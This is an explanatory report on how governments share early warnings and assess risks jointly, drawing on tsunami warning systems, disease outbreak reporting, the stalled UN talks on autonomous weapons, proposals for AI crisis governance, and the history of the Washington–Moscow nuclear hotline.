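# Early warning and joint risk assessment between governments for fast-moving technology

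## What early warning and joint risk assessment between governments are

In *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded*, the Los Angeles Times reported that scientists at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii suspected within minutes that a December 2004 earthquake off Indonesia had caused a tsunami, but had almost no contacts in India or Sri Lanka, where the waves arrived two hours later. The tsunami killed around 230,000 people. After an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, the first alert went out within ten minutes, according to Seven Seas Media's *Pacific Ocean Tsunami* (2025), and authorities in Russia, Japan and the United States ordered millions of people away from the coast.

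The 2004 earthquake was the stronger of the two, which explains part of the difference. But somebody did see the danger in 2004. The countries around the Indian Ocean lacked sensors in the water to confirm it and an agreed way for one government to warn another in time. Within an hour the United States alerted Indonesia and Australia, which belonged to the Pacific warning system. India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives were not members, and the centre's director said that it had nobody from that region "in our address book". The Indian Ocean now has its own warning system, with 27 participating countries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Pacific tsunami shows the power of early warning systems*.

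Governments have set up similar arrangements for nuclear weapons, reactor accidents, epidemics and cyber attacks, and in 2025 and 2026 they announced several for artificial intelligence (AI). These arrangements matter most when a technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate about it.

### What the terms mean

Early warning means detecting a danger and telling those who can act while action can still change the outcome. Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, describes warning as intelligence services telling decision-makers about a threat in order to prompt and enable a response. Under this definition, even a correct forecast is not a warning unless it reaches decision-makers.

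Joint risk assessment means that several governments, or experts they appoint, judge the same evidence by one agreed method to reach a shared view of how likely and how serious a danger is. They can do this on a regular schedule, even when there is no emergency. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes both practices for AI, through a cross-border network to monitor the technology and wider participation in joint assessments of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). According to the proposal, only a few countries now take much part in such assessments or set their procedures.

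Continuous exchange is routine contact between officials before a crisis, so that the channel is staffed and trusted when one comes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades states, includes four signs of this contact: membership of international emergency networks, information-sharing agreements that explicitly cover AI, joint safety notices, and multinational exercises with AI scenarios. Exercises are probably the best evidence of the four, because a state can sign an agreement without ever staffing the office that would carry it out.

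Early warning, joint assessment and continuous exchange differ from a treaty that limits a technology, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids states to make or keep chemical weapons. To write such a treaty, negotiators must define the technology, agree on the limit and usually devise inspections, and a state that joins may have to give something up. Early warning requires a government to send a message, but not to change its laboratories or arsenals. Joint assessment produces a judgement that governments can ignore, and continuous exchange does not require even a shared judgement. All three are therefore easier to agree on than limits, but also weaker, because they do not stop anyone from building anything. They can still be legally binding. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, states wrote a notification duty (an obligation to tell other states about a defined event)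 into a binding convention, though it only requires them to disclose information.

### Six links from danger to response

In every mechanism, someone must detect the danger, assess what it means, notify those at risk, verify the report, decide what to do, and respond. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in *Early warning system* (2017), divides the work into four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication, and preparedness. Between governments, notifying and verifying should be treated as separate steps, because one state holds the facts, another needs them, and the two may distrust each other.

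UNDRR cautions that a failure in one element can cause the whole system to fail. For example, if a hypothetical system needed six elements to work, and each worked 90% of the time independently of the others, the system would work only about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power).

Detection fails when nobody is looking in the right place, or when those looking have no reason to tell the government. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency that runs the Hawaiian centre, had no buoys in the Indian Ocean in 2004. For AI, private companies hold the instruments. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed, and that governments therefore need information from developers at home and a way to track progress abroad.

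Assessment can fail even when evidence is plentiful. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) reconstructs what American officials could see before Japan attacked their Pacific fleet in December 1941. They could read secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves. But the evidence pointing to an attack on Hawaii (the signals) was scattered across several agencies, amid a much larger mass of indications pointing to Siberia or a Japanese advance southward, which Wohlstetter called noise. Bureaucracy delayed some signals and security rules kept others from being shared, so nobody at the centre put them together. Planners also struggled to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win, as the History News Network recounts in *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The foreword to *Pearl Harbor* attributes the danger more to "a poverty of expectations" than to a lack of skill in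 reading signals. If that is right, collecting more data helps only so far and may add noise.

AI poses a further difficulty because assessors have little history to judge by. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may come too late to prevent harm.

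Notification depends on the trigger, the agreed condition that turns an event into one that somebody must report or act on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens harm. When the researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for international coordination, two for a lesser alert and three for neither. Those three included an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin, which had been included as a near miss. Because the researchers chose and judged the cases themselves, the exercise cannot show how often triggers fail, but it is more useful for showing how they fail. The problem often arises before anyone applies the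 threshold, which is useless if it requires data that nobody holds or counts a kind of harm that nobody has defined.

The same researchers found that existing laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) becomes a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer who detects the theft may never learn of the damage, because it happens elsewhere. By contrast, the World Health Organization (WHO) requires states to report every case of a few diseases, such as smallpox, however small the outbreak. Laws that assess incidents one at a time also miss harms that accumulate. Gomez and colleagues cite the deepfake images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak. A single image might rank as a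 minor or moderate harm.

Verifying a warning protects its recipient from acting on a mistake. In November 2002, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Officials in Hawaii would once have routinely evacuated the shore, but ocean sensors showed that the wave would be only about an inch high when it arrived, the Los Angeles Times reported, so nobody had to move. No such instrument exists yet for AI. Developers publish different thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) finds no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

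Governments may fail to act even on a confirmed warning. George and Holl (1997) argue in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* that early warning is necessary for prevention but not sufficient. In The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, a former US intelligence officer gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American agencies correctly and publicly forecast the invasion, yet governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and sharply increased arms deliveries only after Russian troops had crossed the border. The officer attributes such failures partly to incentives, since a leader who acts on a false warning faces visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is spread across many people. The officer also notes that leaders vary in how well they understand probabilities and that no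 single office is responsible for turning warnings into action.

The argument is persuasive about incentives, but it draws only on warnings that proved right, and leaders cannot tell at the time which ones will. Some of the delay may also have been deliberate, since the threat of sanctions deters only until governments impose them.

Warnings cannot replace preparation for the response. Japan's meteorological agency issued extensive warnings in March 2011, but the tsunami still killed more than 18,000 people, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Earthquake off Russian coast prompts tsunami warnings and mass evacuations in Pacific* (2025). In 2025, sirens sounded in the Russian coastal town of Severo-Kurilsk, 2,700 residents went to higher ground, and nobody died when waves of up to five metres flooded the port. UNDRR's *A unified oceanic commitment to tsunami preparedness*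 credits this outcome to years of drills and investment. The response also depends on timing. Governments often activate systems for predicting violent conflict so late that de-escalation is the only option left, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response*.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A false alarm is a warning about an event that proves harmless or did not happen. When real dangers are rare, most of the warnings from even a good test are false alarms. The table compares two tests that a warning office might apply to 1,000 reports in a year, 5 of which concern real dangers. All the figures are invented, and the results are averages, so some include half an event.

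| | Looser test | Stricter test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of real dangers caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of harmless reports wrongly flagged | 10% | 1% |
| True alarms | 4.5 | 3 |
| False alarms | 99.5 | about 10 |
| All alarms | about 104 | about 13 |
| Share of alarms that are true | about 4% | about 23% |
| Real dangers missed | 0.5 | 2 |

The looser test catches 90% of real dangers, but about 96 of every 100 alarms it raises are false, because 10% of the 995 harmless reports is far more than 90% of the 5 real ones. The stricter test raises about 90 fewer false alarms but misses two of the five dangers. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the looser test, reacting to every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm averted by a true alarm is more than about 22 times the harm done by reacting to a false one (99.5 divided by 4.5). That may be true of a hurried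 evacuation before a great tsunami, but it is less clear for shutting a border or halting an industry.

Suppose the office puts the 104 alarms through a second test, just as accurate as the looser one and independent of it. About 4 true and 10 false alarms remain, so 29% are true, and the office has missed only about one of the five dangers. Both results are better than the stricter test's. But a second test takes time, and a fast-moving danger may leave none. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell treat this as the analyst's central choice, whether to alert the decision-maker now or wait until more is known while the situation keeps changing. Frequent false alarms also wear down the people who receive them, as they did before Pearl Harbor.

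### Why states hide warnings, and why they send them

A state often has reasons not to pass on what it knows. Other countries may close their borders to its goods and travellers, or it may have to admit a fault of its own. A detailed warning can also expose commercial secrets or reveal how the state's spies got the information.

The best measurements come from disease reporting. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied how 54 African countries responded to two changes in the consequences of reporting meningitis. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that reported the disease had reason to fear that officials would single out their citizens. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed an epidemic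 threshold. Under the Saudi rule, an additional 5% of countries stopped reporting cases each year compared with the earlier trend. About 6% more countries reported each year after the subsidised vaccine was introduced.

The evidence is firmer for the reward than for the penalty. When the researchers used measles reports as a control, the rise held but the fall was only borderline significant. Still, the fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries historically prone to the disease. Governments outside the belt could most plausibly claim to have no outbreak. WHO also standardised its reporting method when the vaccine scheme began, which may explain some of the rise.

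However, a government may fail to report an outbreak because it lacks the means to identify it. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019), which covers outbreaks from 1996 to 2014, offers evidence that unwillingness to report causes delays. But field epidemiologists who took part in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) named shortages of staff and laboratories as well as political and bureaucratic obstacles. Punishing late reports will do little to help a country that cannot test for the disease.

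Secrecy calls for a different remedy. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal another state's violations of international rules but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. An international body that can keep secrets eases that fear, because it can analyse the intelligence and act on it without publishing it. *Secrets in Global Governance* extends the argument to commercially sensitive information. This approach conflicts with the usual demand for openness, and its drawback is that states without access to the evidence must take the body's judgement on trust.

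A state can gain by sending a warning even without payment. It may get help while the problem is still small, and it may keep its credibility, since the news often gets out anyway. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links internet access and a free press with faster outbreak reports. The state can also expect warnings in return, a point Kamal Kishore, the head of UNDRR, made after the Kamchatka earthquake (UNDRR, 2025). Countries thousands of kilometres apart face the same wave, and none can warn its own citizens properly without measurements from the ocean between them. This reasoning is strongest when a danger crosses borders and gives no state an advantage, and weaker when states want the dangerous thing for themselves, as they may with a powerful weapon or a frontier AI model.

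### Questions to put to each mechanism

A nuclear hotline and a panel of atmospheric scientists have little in common on the surface. Six questions make them comparable:

- **Trigger:** What event or threshold sets off a warning, and does it require that harm has already happened?
- **Sender:** Who must send the warning, and to which point of contact, meaning a named office that a state keeps reachable at an agreed address and hours?
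- **Deadline:** How soon must the warning go out, and does the clock start with the event or with its discovery?
- **Check:** Who can test whether the warning is true, and with whose data?
- **Consequence:** What must the recipients do next, and does the sender get help or punishment?
- **Record:** How did the mechanism perform when a real danger or a false alarm tested it? A channel that has carried no warnings may have had nothing to report, or its members may have kept quiet.

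## Autonomous weapons: why treaty talks lag behind a technology

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. These weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Each CCW protocol bans or restricts a kind of weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or strikes indiscriminately. After 13 years of talks, the CCW has no protocol on autonomous weapons, and its members have not yet agreed to negotiate one. The talks began well before armies used such weapons widely, so a late start does not explain the delay.

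### From a mandate to talk to a mandate to draft

In November 2013 the CCW's member states formally agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally for four or five days in each of the next three years. At the end of 2016 a review conference, which the CCW holds about every five years, set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts open to all members. The group first met in November 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

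In 2023 the members asked the experts for something more concrete. According to the United Nations record of that decision, the experts were to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. They had to start on the text before anyone had decided whether it would be a treaty or a voluntary guide.

The group finished on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that it had met formally for ten days a year for three years, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, require human judgement and control, and list measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility. Austria's delegate called the result "quite below our expectations", because a few delegations had brought fundamental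 changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared.

The members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with the elements. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, described two plans for a binding protocol. One came from a group of seven states led by no single region, and the other from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee. (Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.) The Science Diplomat (November 2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reported a much slower American plan.

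| Plan | Time allowed | Intended result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | 25 days of negotiation in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding agreement |
| Decision of 21 November 2026 | Two years | An instrument whose legal force is still open |

The decision keeps Schialer's two-year timeline but drops the protocol. Members will choose between binding and voluntary rules only when the drafting ends. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the decision "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

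### Where the time goes

The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for the CCW to move to negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. Three weeks later, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the CCW's final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026), and the members settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. The vote somewhat overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution called for an instrument but did not specify that it be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

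The rule also lets a state hold up the talks through procedural objections alone. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the members met informally. The next annual meeting was cut from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes. In *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Varella (2025) links this history of procedural disputes to the difficulty of finding a chair for the 2026 conference. That conference opened with another Russian objection, which forced delegates to cancel some formal meetings, and ended after four in the morning, when delegates had spent hours on a few words.

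The argument for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. In den Bosch credited the CCW with letting states with different security perspectives engage directly with one another. Russia's delegate called it the best possible platform and warned against moving the subject elsewhere. But a state that opposes new rules has reason to prefer a forum where it can veto them.

Even without obstruction, negotiators have little time. If a conference day holds two three-hour sessions, ten days a year come to 60 hours, or about 28 minutes for each of the 128 members. The seven states wanted almost as many days for the subject in 2027 alone as the expert group had in the previous three years.

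The experts have spent much of their time on definitions. An automatic gun that shoots down rockets approaching a ship and a drone that picks out a soldier may both fire without an operator choosing the target, and a navy that owns the gun will want a definition that excludes it. The experts agreed on a description only in September 2026, and the disagreement over human control continues. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, while Russia wants each state to decide what form the control should take.

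Autonomy is also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. Software that helps a rescue drone find a lost hiker can also help a military drone find a soldier. For this reason, states agreed in the 2019 guiding principles that CCW measures should not hamper progress in peaceful uses or access to them. Negotiators therefore cannot simply ban the underlying technology and have to argue about how armies use it.

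Such a rule is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for its operator's approval may depend on a software setting that the owner can change after the inspectors leave. Agreements on AI in general have the same problem. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Without some access of this kind, a rival would have to take China's word for what its models can do.

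Governments also lack technical staff. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which they say is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. They describe the diplomats who would have to negotiate on AI as largely unaware of its implications. The CCW's expert group is a partial exception, because its mandate called for legal, military and technological expertise. In den Bosch said that a draft text introduced in 2024, a decade into the talks, had moved delegates from political positioning to technical discussion.

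After signing a treaty, each state binds itself under its own law by ratifying it. Members adopted the CCW's most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, in November 2003, and it entered into force in November 2006, after 20 states had consented to it. If the experts finish an autonomous weapons protocol in 2028 and ratification goes at the same speed, the rules will begin to bind in late 2031, 18 years after the first mandate, and only for the states that have joined. Some treaties, such as the ozone agreement, avoid part of this wait by letting members tighten existing limits without ratifying again, but that does not help with a new protocol.

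### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a more general reason why control comes late in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can change its course cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do and can hardly justify restrictions. By the time the harm is plain, companies have invested in the technology, and users and other systems depend on it, so changing course is slow and expensive.

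Both halves of the dilemma appear in the Geneva talks. Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that there were still no convincing arguments for preventive limits, and that autonomous weapons might reduce harm by helping armies comply with the laws of war. A government can always say this before much harm has occurred. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. If they are right, the members are somewhere between Collingridge's two stages, with some evidence of harm and some room left to act, and have chosen to draft for two more years.

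Yet the dilemma does not fully explain this case. Years ago, many governments already thought they knew enough to ask for rules, and in September 2025, 42 of them said they were ready to negotiate. Better knowledge would not necessarily have persuaded a state that wanted the weapons.

Collingridge advised favouring choices that are easy to correct, since people will often get them wrong. Early warning and joint assessment help with the first half of the dilemma by shortening the period in which governments do not know a technology's effects. They do much less about the second half, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is entrenched. A government that receives an early warning about a weapon its army already relies on would still find it hard to give the weapon up.

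### AI's pace against the conference calendar

The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Between those two results, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met for ten days, and the members' annual meeting added 31 minutes.

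Progress on freelance work is weak evidence about whether a drone can tell a soldier from a farmer or keep working when an enemy jams its signals. The top score also overstates how well leading models do in general, since Anthropic's results put two others at about 21%. But even 21% is an eightfold rise in 13 months, while the new drafting mandate runs for two years. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said at the end of the November conference.

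How much a treaty's slowness matters depends on the rule. A requirement that a human must be able to judge and control an attack can still apply after many generations of software, and in den Bosch said that the group had tried to write a description that would stand the test of time. But a threshold that names a level of capability could be out of date before the first state ratifies the treaty. A slow treaty may therefore still be worth having for principles, but it is poorly suited to anything that depends on what the newest systems can do, including most warnings about them.

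### Are interests the real obstacle?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international AI governance as a whole has stalled because the main players want different things, and that better foresight or better meetings would not solve the problem. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and sees no reason to constrain them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China will not open its models to inspectors. Middle powers worry more about getting access to the technology than about restricting it, and companies profit from secrecy and speed. The researchers conclude that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

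The researchers find support in history. States agreed on two nuclear conventions within months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international banking rules and a Financial Stability Board to oversee the financial system. They argue that a crisis shortens the time for decisions, concentrates authority and weakens vetoes. It is most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers alike, and when the field already has institutions and respected experts.

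Because such an opening closes quickly, most of their advice is about preparation. Governments should draft treaty texts in advance, settling the scope, main obligations and enforcement method but leaving modules they can adapt to the event. The United States had drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before states agreed on the phase-down in 2016. Drafting could also start before governments settle the most contentious questions, which could wait until they bring the text into force.

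The researchers also propose giving national AI safety institutes, which now mainly test models and advise, formal mandates to respond to crises. A government would define trigger conditions in advance. Once an event met them, officials could demand data from companies, temporarily restrict a system and activate international contacts, all subject to court review. Teams of experts from several institutes could respond together, probably starting with allied countries that already share intelligence.

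Their third proposal is for private back-channels between decision-makers and between technical experts, modelled partly on the Cold War hotline. Wilkinson and colleagues consider open multilateral talks too slow for an emergency, but value them as a place to develop the shared vocabulary that both sides will need in a private call. On this view, the Geneva experts' agreed description of an autonomous weapon has some use even if no treaty follows.

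### The case against waiting for a crisis

Relying on a crisis means accepting that people will be hurt first, and some harms from AI might be too large or too lasting to learn from. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "second-best" and do not claim that crises are desirable. They also concede that crises often fail to produce good rules. COVID-19 was large and urgent enough that it should have brought governments together, but states competed for vaccines and quarrelled over the virus's origin. Climate change has produced commitments that fall short of the problem. After the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but little new international governance followed because no institution was responsible for creating it.

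When talks do produce rules, the countries taking part write them. The researchers point out that poorer countries had little influence over the banking rules that followed the financial crisis, although the crisis had hit them too.

Their conditions also suggest that AI may be a bad candidate. An AI attack or accident would probably hurt some countries more than others, and its cause might be disputed for months. If one state's autonomous weapons won a battle, its rivals might respond by building more of their own. Autonomous weapons have already caused alarm in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East without changing the votes of the states that oppose a treaty. Those wars show that harm alone is not enough to change these states' positions, although they are not the sudden shock, shared by all the great powers, that the researchers have in mind.

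The paper also cannot show how often a crisis leads to agreement, or how often states agree without one, because it examines only three crises in detail and selected them partly for the variety of the responses. The CCW's own 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a counterexample, since its members agreed to it before armies had used the weapons widely and without a catastrophe forcing them to act.

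### What would tell the two explanations apart

In Geneva, the effects of procedure and of states' interests are hard to separate because states pursue their interests through procedure. When Russia objects to an agenda, the meeting loses time because of the consensus rule, but also because Russia chose to use it. Cases in which one factor changes and the other stays roughly the same are more informative.

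The laser ban is one of them. Members worked under the same consensus practice and the same need to ratify, but they still agreed on a prohibition, presumably because no major power thought it was giving up much. This suggests that states can act early under consensus when their interests allow it.

In 1996 the CCW's members agreed only on landmine restrictions that many of them considered weak. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside the convention. They adopted the text in September 1997, less than a year after the invitation, and signed it that December. Negotiating outside the convention removed the delay for states that wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

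These two cases favour Wilkinson and colleagues' explanation of why the strongest military powers remain unbound by treaty, and the procedural explanation of why other states have to wait for them. But they are only two cases, and a weapon that few armies valued is easier to ban than a technology that the leading armies expect to need.

The next few years could provide better evidence of whether states' interests or slow procedures are holding up a treaty. Some observers and former officials already want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW. If such talks began and the main producers of autonomous weapons accepted the result, that would weigh heavily against the view that interests are the obstacle. A quick treaty without those producers would repeat the landmine result. Inside the CCW, if the drafters get more time and the United States and Russia accept the content by 2028, leaving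 only details of wording, then short sessions and slow drafting were a large part of the problem. If the two countries accept nearly all of the wording but still refuse to be bound by it, more conference days would not have helped.

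## Hotlines and notification centres between nuclear powers

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and ten months later their leaders had a direct link. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) describes the agreement that created it as the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, although it limited no weapons. The link came quickly partly because of earlier drafting. Both governments had included faster communication between leaders in their disarmament proposals in the spring and summer of 1962, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, but the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its programme. After the crisis, the United States offered the link as a separate measure, and the Soviet Union accepted. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare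 for this sequence, in which they adopt an earlier proposal after a crisis.

### The slow letters of October 1962

At 4:43 p.m. Moscow time on 26 October, a messenger brought the American embassy a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering to stop shipping arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. The letter took more than eleven hours to reach the White House, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. The *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) shows that the embassy marked its English text 7 p.m., so most of the delay probably came after the translation, in sending and delivering the text. Before Kennedy answered, a tougher letter arrived, which also demanded that American missiles leave Turkey.

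Both sides improvised faster routes, but these had their own problems. A Soviet intelligence officer in Washington suggested a similar deal to a television reporter over lunch, and the reporter's note soon reached Kennedy. The president's advisers took this proposal and the letter for one coordinated offer, but the officer was acting on his own initiative. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, Moscow broadcast his message by radio. Kennedy answered the broadcast because the official text had not yet reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). Radio was quick but public, which makes it a poor way to explore a compromise.

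### A teleprinter, not a red telephone

The two governments signed a short agreement on 20 June 1963. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) required each to keep its end of the link working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, but it did not require either to send any. The United States had argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the line, so the agreement set no conditions for using it.

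In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union specified some events that would require them to notify each other. Each promised to tell the other at once about an accidental or unauthorised event that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of any missile launch that would extend beyond its territory in the other's direction.

The first link was a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the governments chose text because a telephone would have made leaders rely too much on rapid translation, while a written message gave them time to read carefully before they replied. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, so neither had to trust the other's translators.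 They encrypted the messages with single-use tapes delivered through their embassies, which let them communicate without revealing their more sensitive codes.

Operators sent the first test message on 30 August 1963, using the "quick brown fox" sentence, which contains every letter of the English alphabet. They kept testing the line every day, with the Americans sending on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones. The texts included passages from Shakespeare and Chekhov. A Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident, and because messages went out every hour, staff would discover a break long before a leader needed the line.

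The hotline gained satellite circuits in 1978, fax in 1986 and email in 2008, but these upgrades have not necessarily made it robust. Miller cites a 1991 judgement by the strategist Desmond Ball that the hotline would not survive a strategic nuclear exchange. If that is still true, it may help leaders avoid a nuclear war but would probably not help them end one.

### What leaders have used the line for

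Accounts differ on when the Washington–Moscow hotline was first used. The Arms Control Association dates its first use to Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. The State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the first substantive message to 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War. The later date is probably safer for the first exchange between leaders, since the department's historians also published the messages.

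The first message, from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, arrived in Washington at 7:59 a.m. President Lyndon Johnson approved an answer at 8:47, American operators sent it at 8:57, and their Soviet counterparts received it at 8:59, according to the source note to *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967). Transmitting the answer took two minutes of that hour, and reading, translating and drafting took most of the rest.

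Johnson and Kosygin exchanged 20 messages in six days. Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a later discussion of the messages with Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson, who had advised Johnson during the exchanges. Thompson singled out one message as a success. On 8 June, Johnson told Kosygin about a torpedo attack on the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the eastern Mediterranean, and explained that American aircraft were on their way there. Without the explanation, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

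Other exchanges went less well. On 6 June, Johnson proposed that both countries support a ceasefire with a prompt withdrawal of forces. Kosygin did not reply for more than eight hours. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, and Kosygin then tried to back out of it. Thompson attributed this to a Soviet communications problem. The Soviet government could apparently reach the White House faster than it could coordinate with its own delegation in New York.

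On 10 June, Kosygin threatened action, "including military", unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained those words, which would have been much harder after a telephone call. Johnson sent a calm, reassuring reply by teleprinter, but he also approved his advisers' suggestion to send the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean as a threat. Saunders, in *Memorandum for the Record*, reports that the CIA's director expected Soviet submarines to tell Moscow immediately that the fleet had turned. The crisis passed when Israel stopped fighting, partly because, as Miller notes, it had finished capturing the Golan Heights, so the hotline's contribution is hard to isolate.

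President Richard Nixon used the hotline during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 and the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. His adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that Nixon sent the 1971 message "to keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter said he used the hotline for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The two governments have never released a complete list of the messages. In the known cases, leaders mostly used the hotline to bargain over conventional wars, and seldom to warn each other about accidents.

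### Centres for routine notices

Governments also need to send each other routine military notices, which do not require a president's attention. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, and both opened in 1988. The centres use satellite links that are similar to the hotline's but separate. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the centres have no crisis-management role and mainly exchange the notices that treaties require.

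The American centre is part of the State Department and is staffed around the clock. According to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), it exchanged information with more than 55 governments in 2012, and its officers work in six languages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that staff test the line to Moscow every two hours by contacting a person at the other end, and that the governments also use it for ad hoc messages.

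Most treaty notices use a fixed form with agreed fields. A tired officer can translate a form more reliably than a letter. The receiving officer can also confirm that a notice has arrived without needing a minister's permission.

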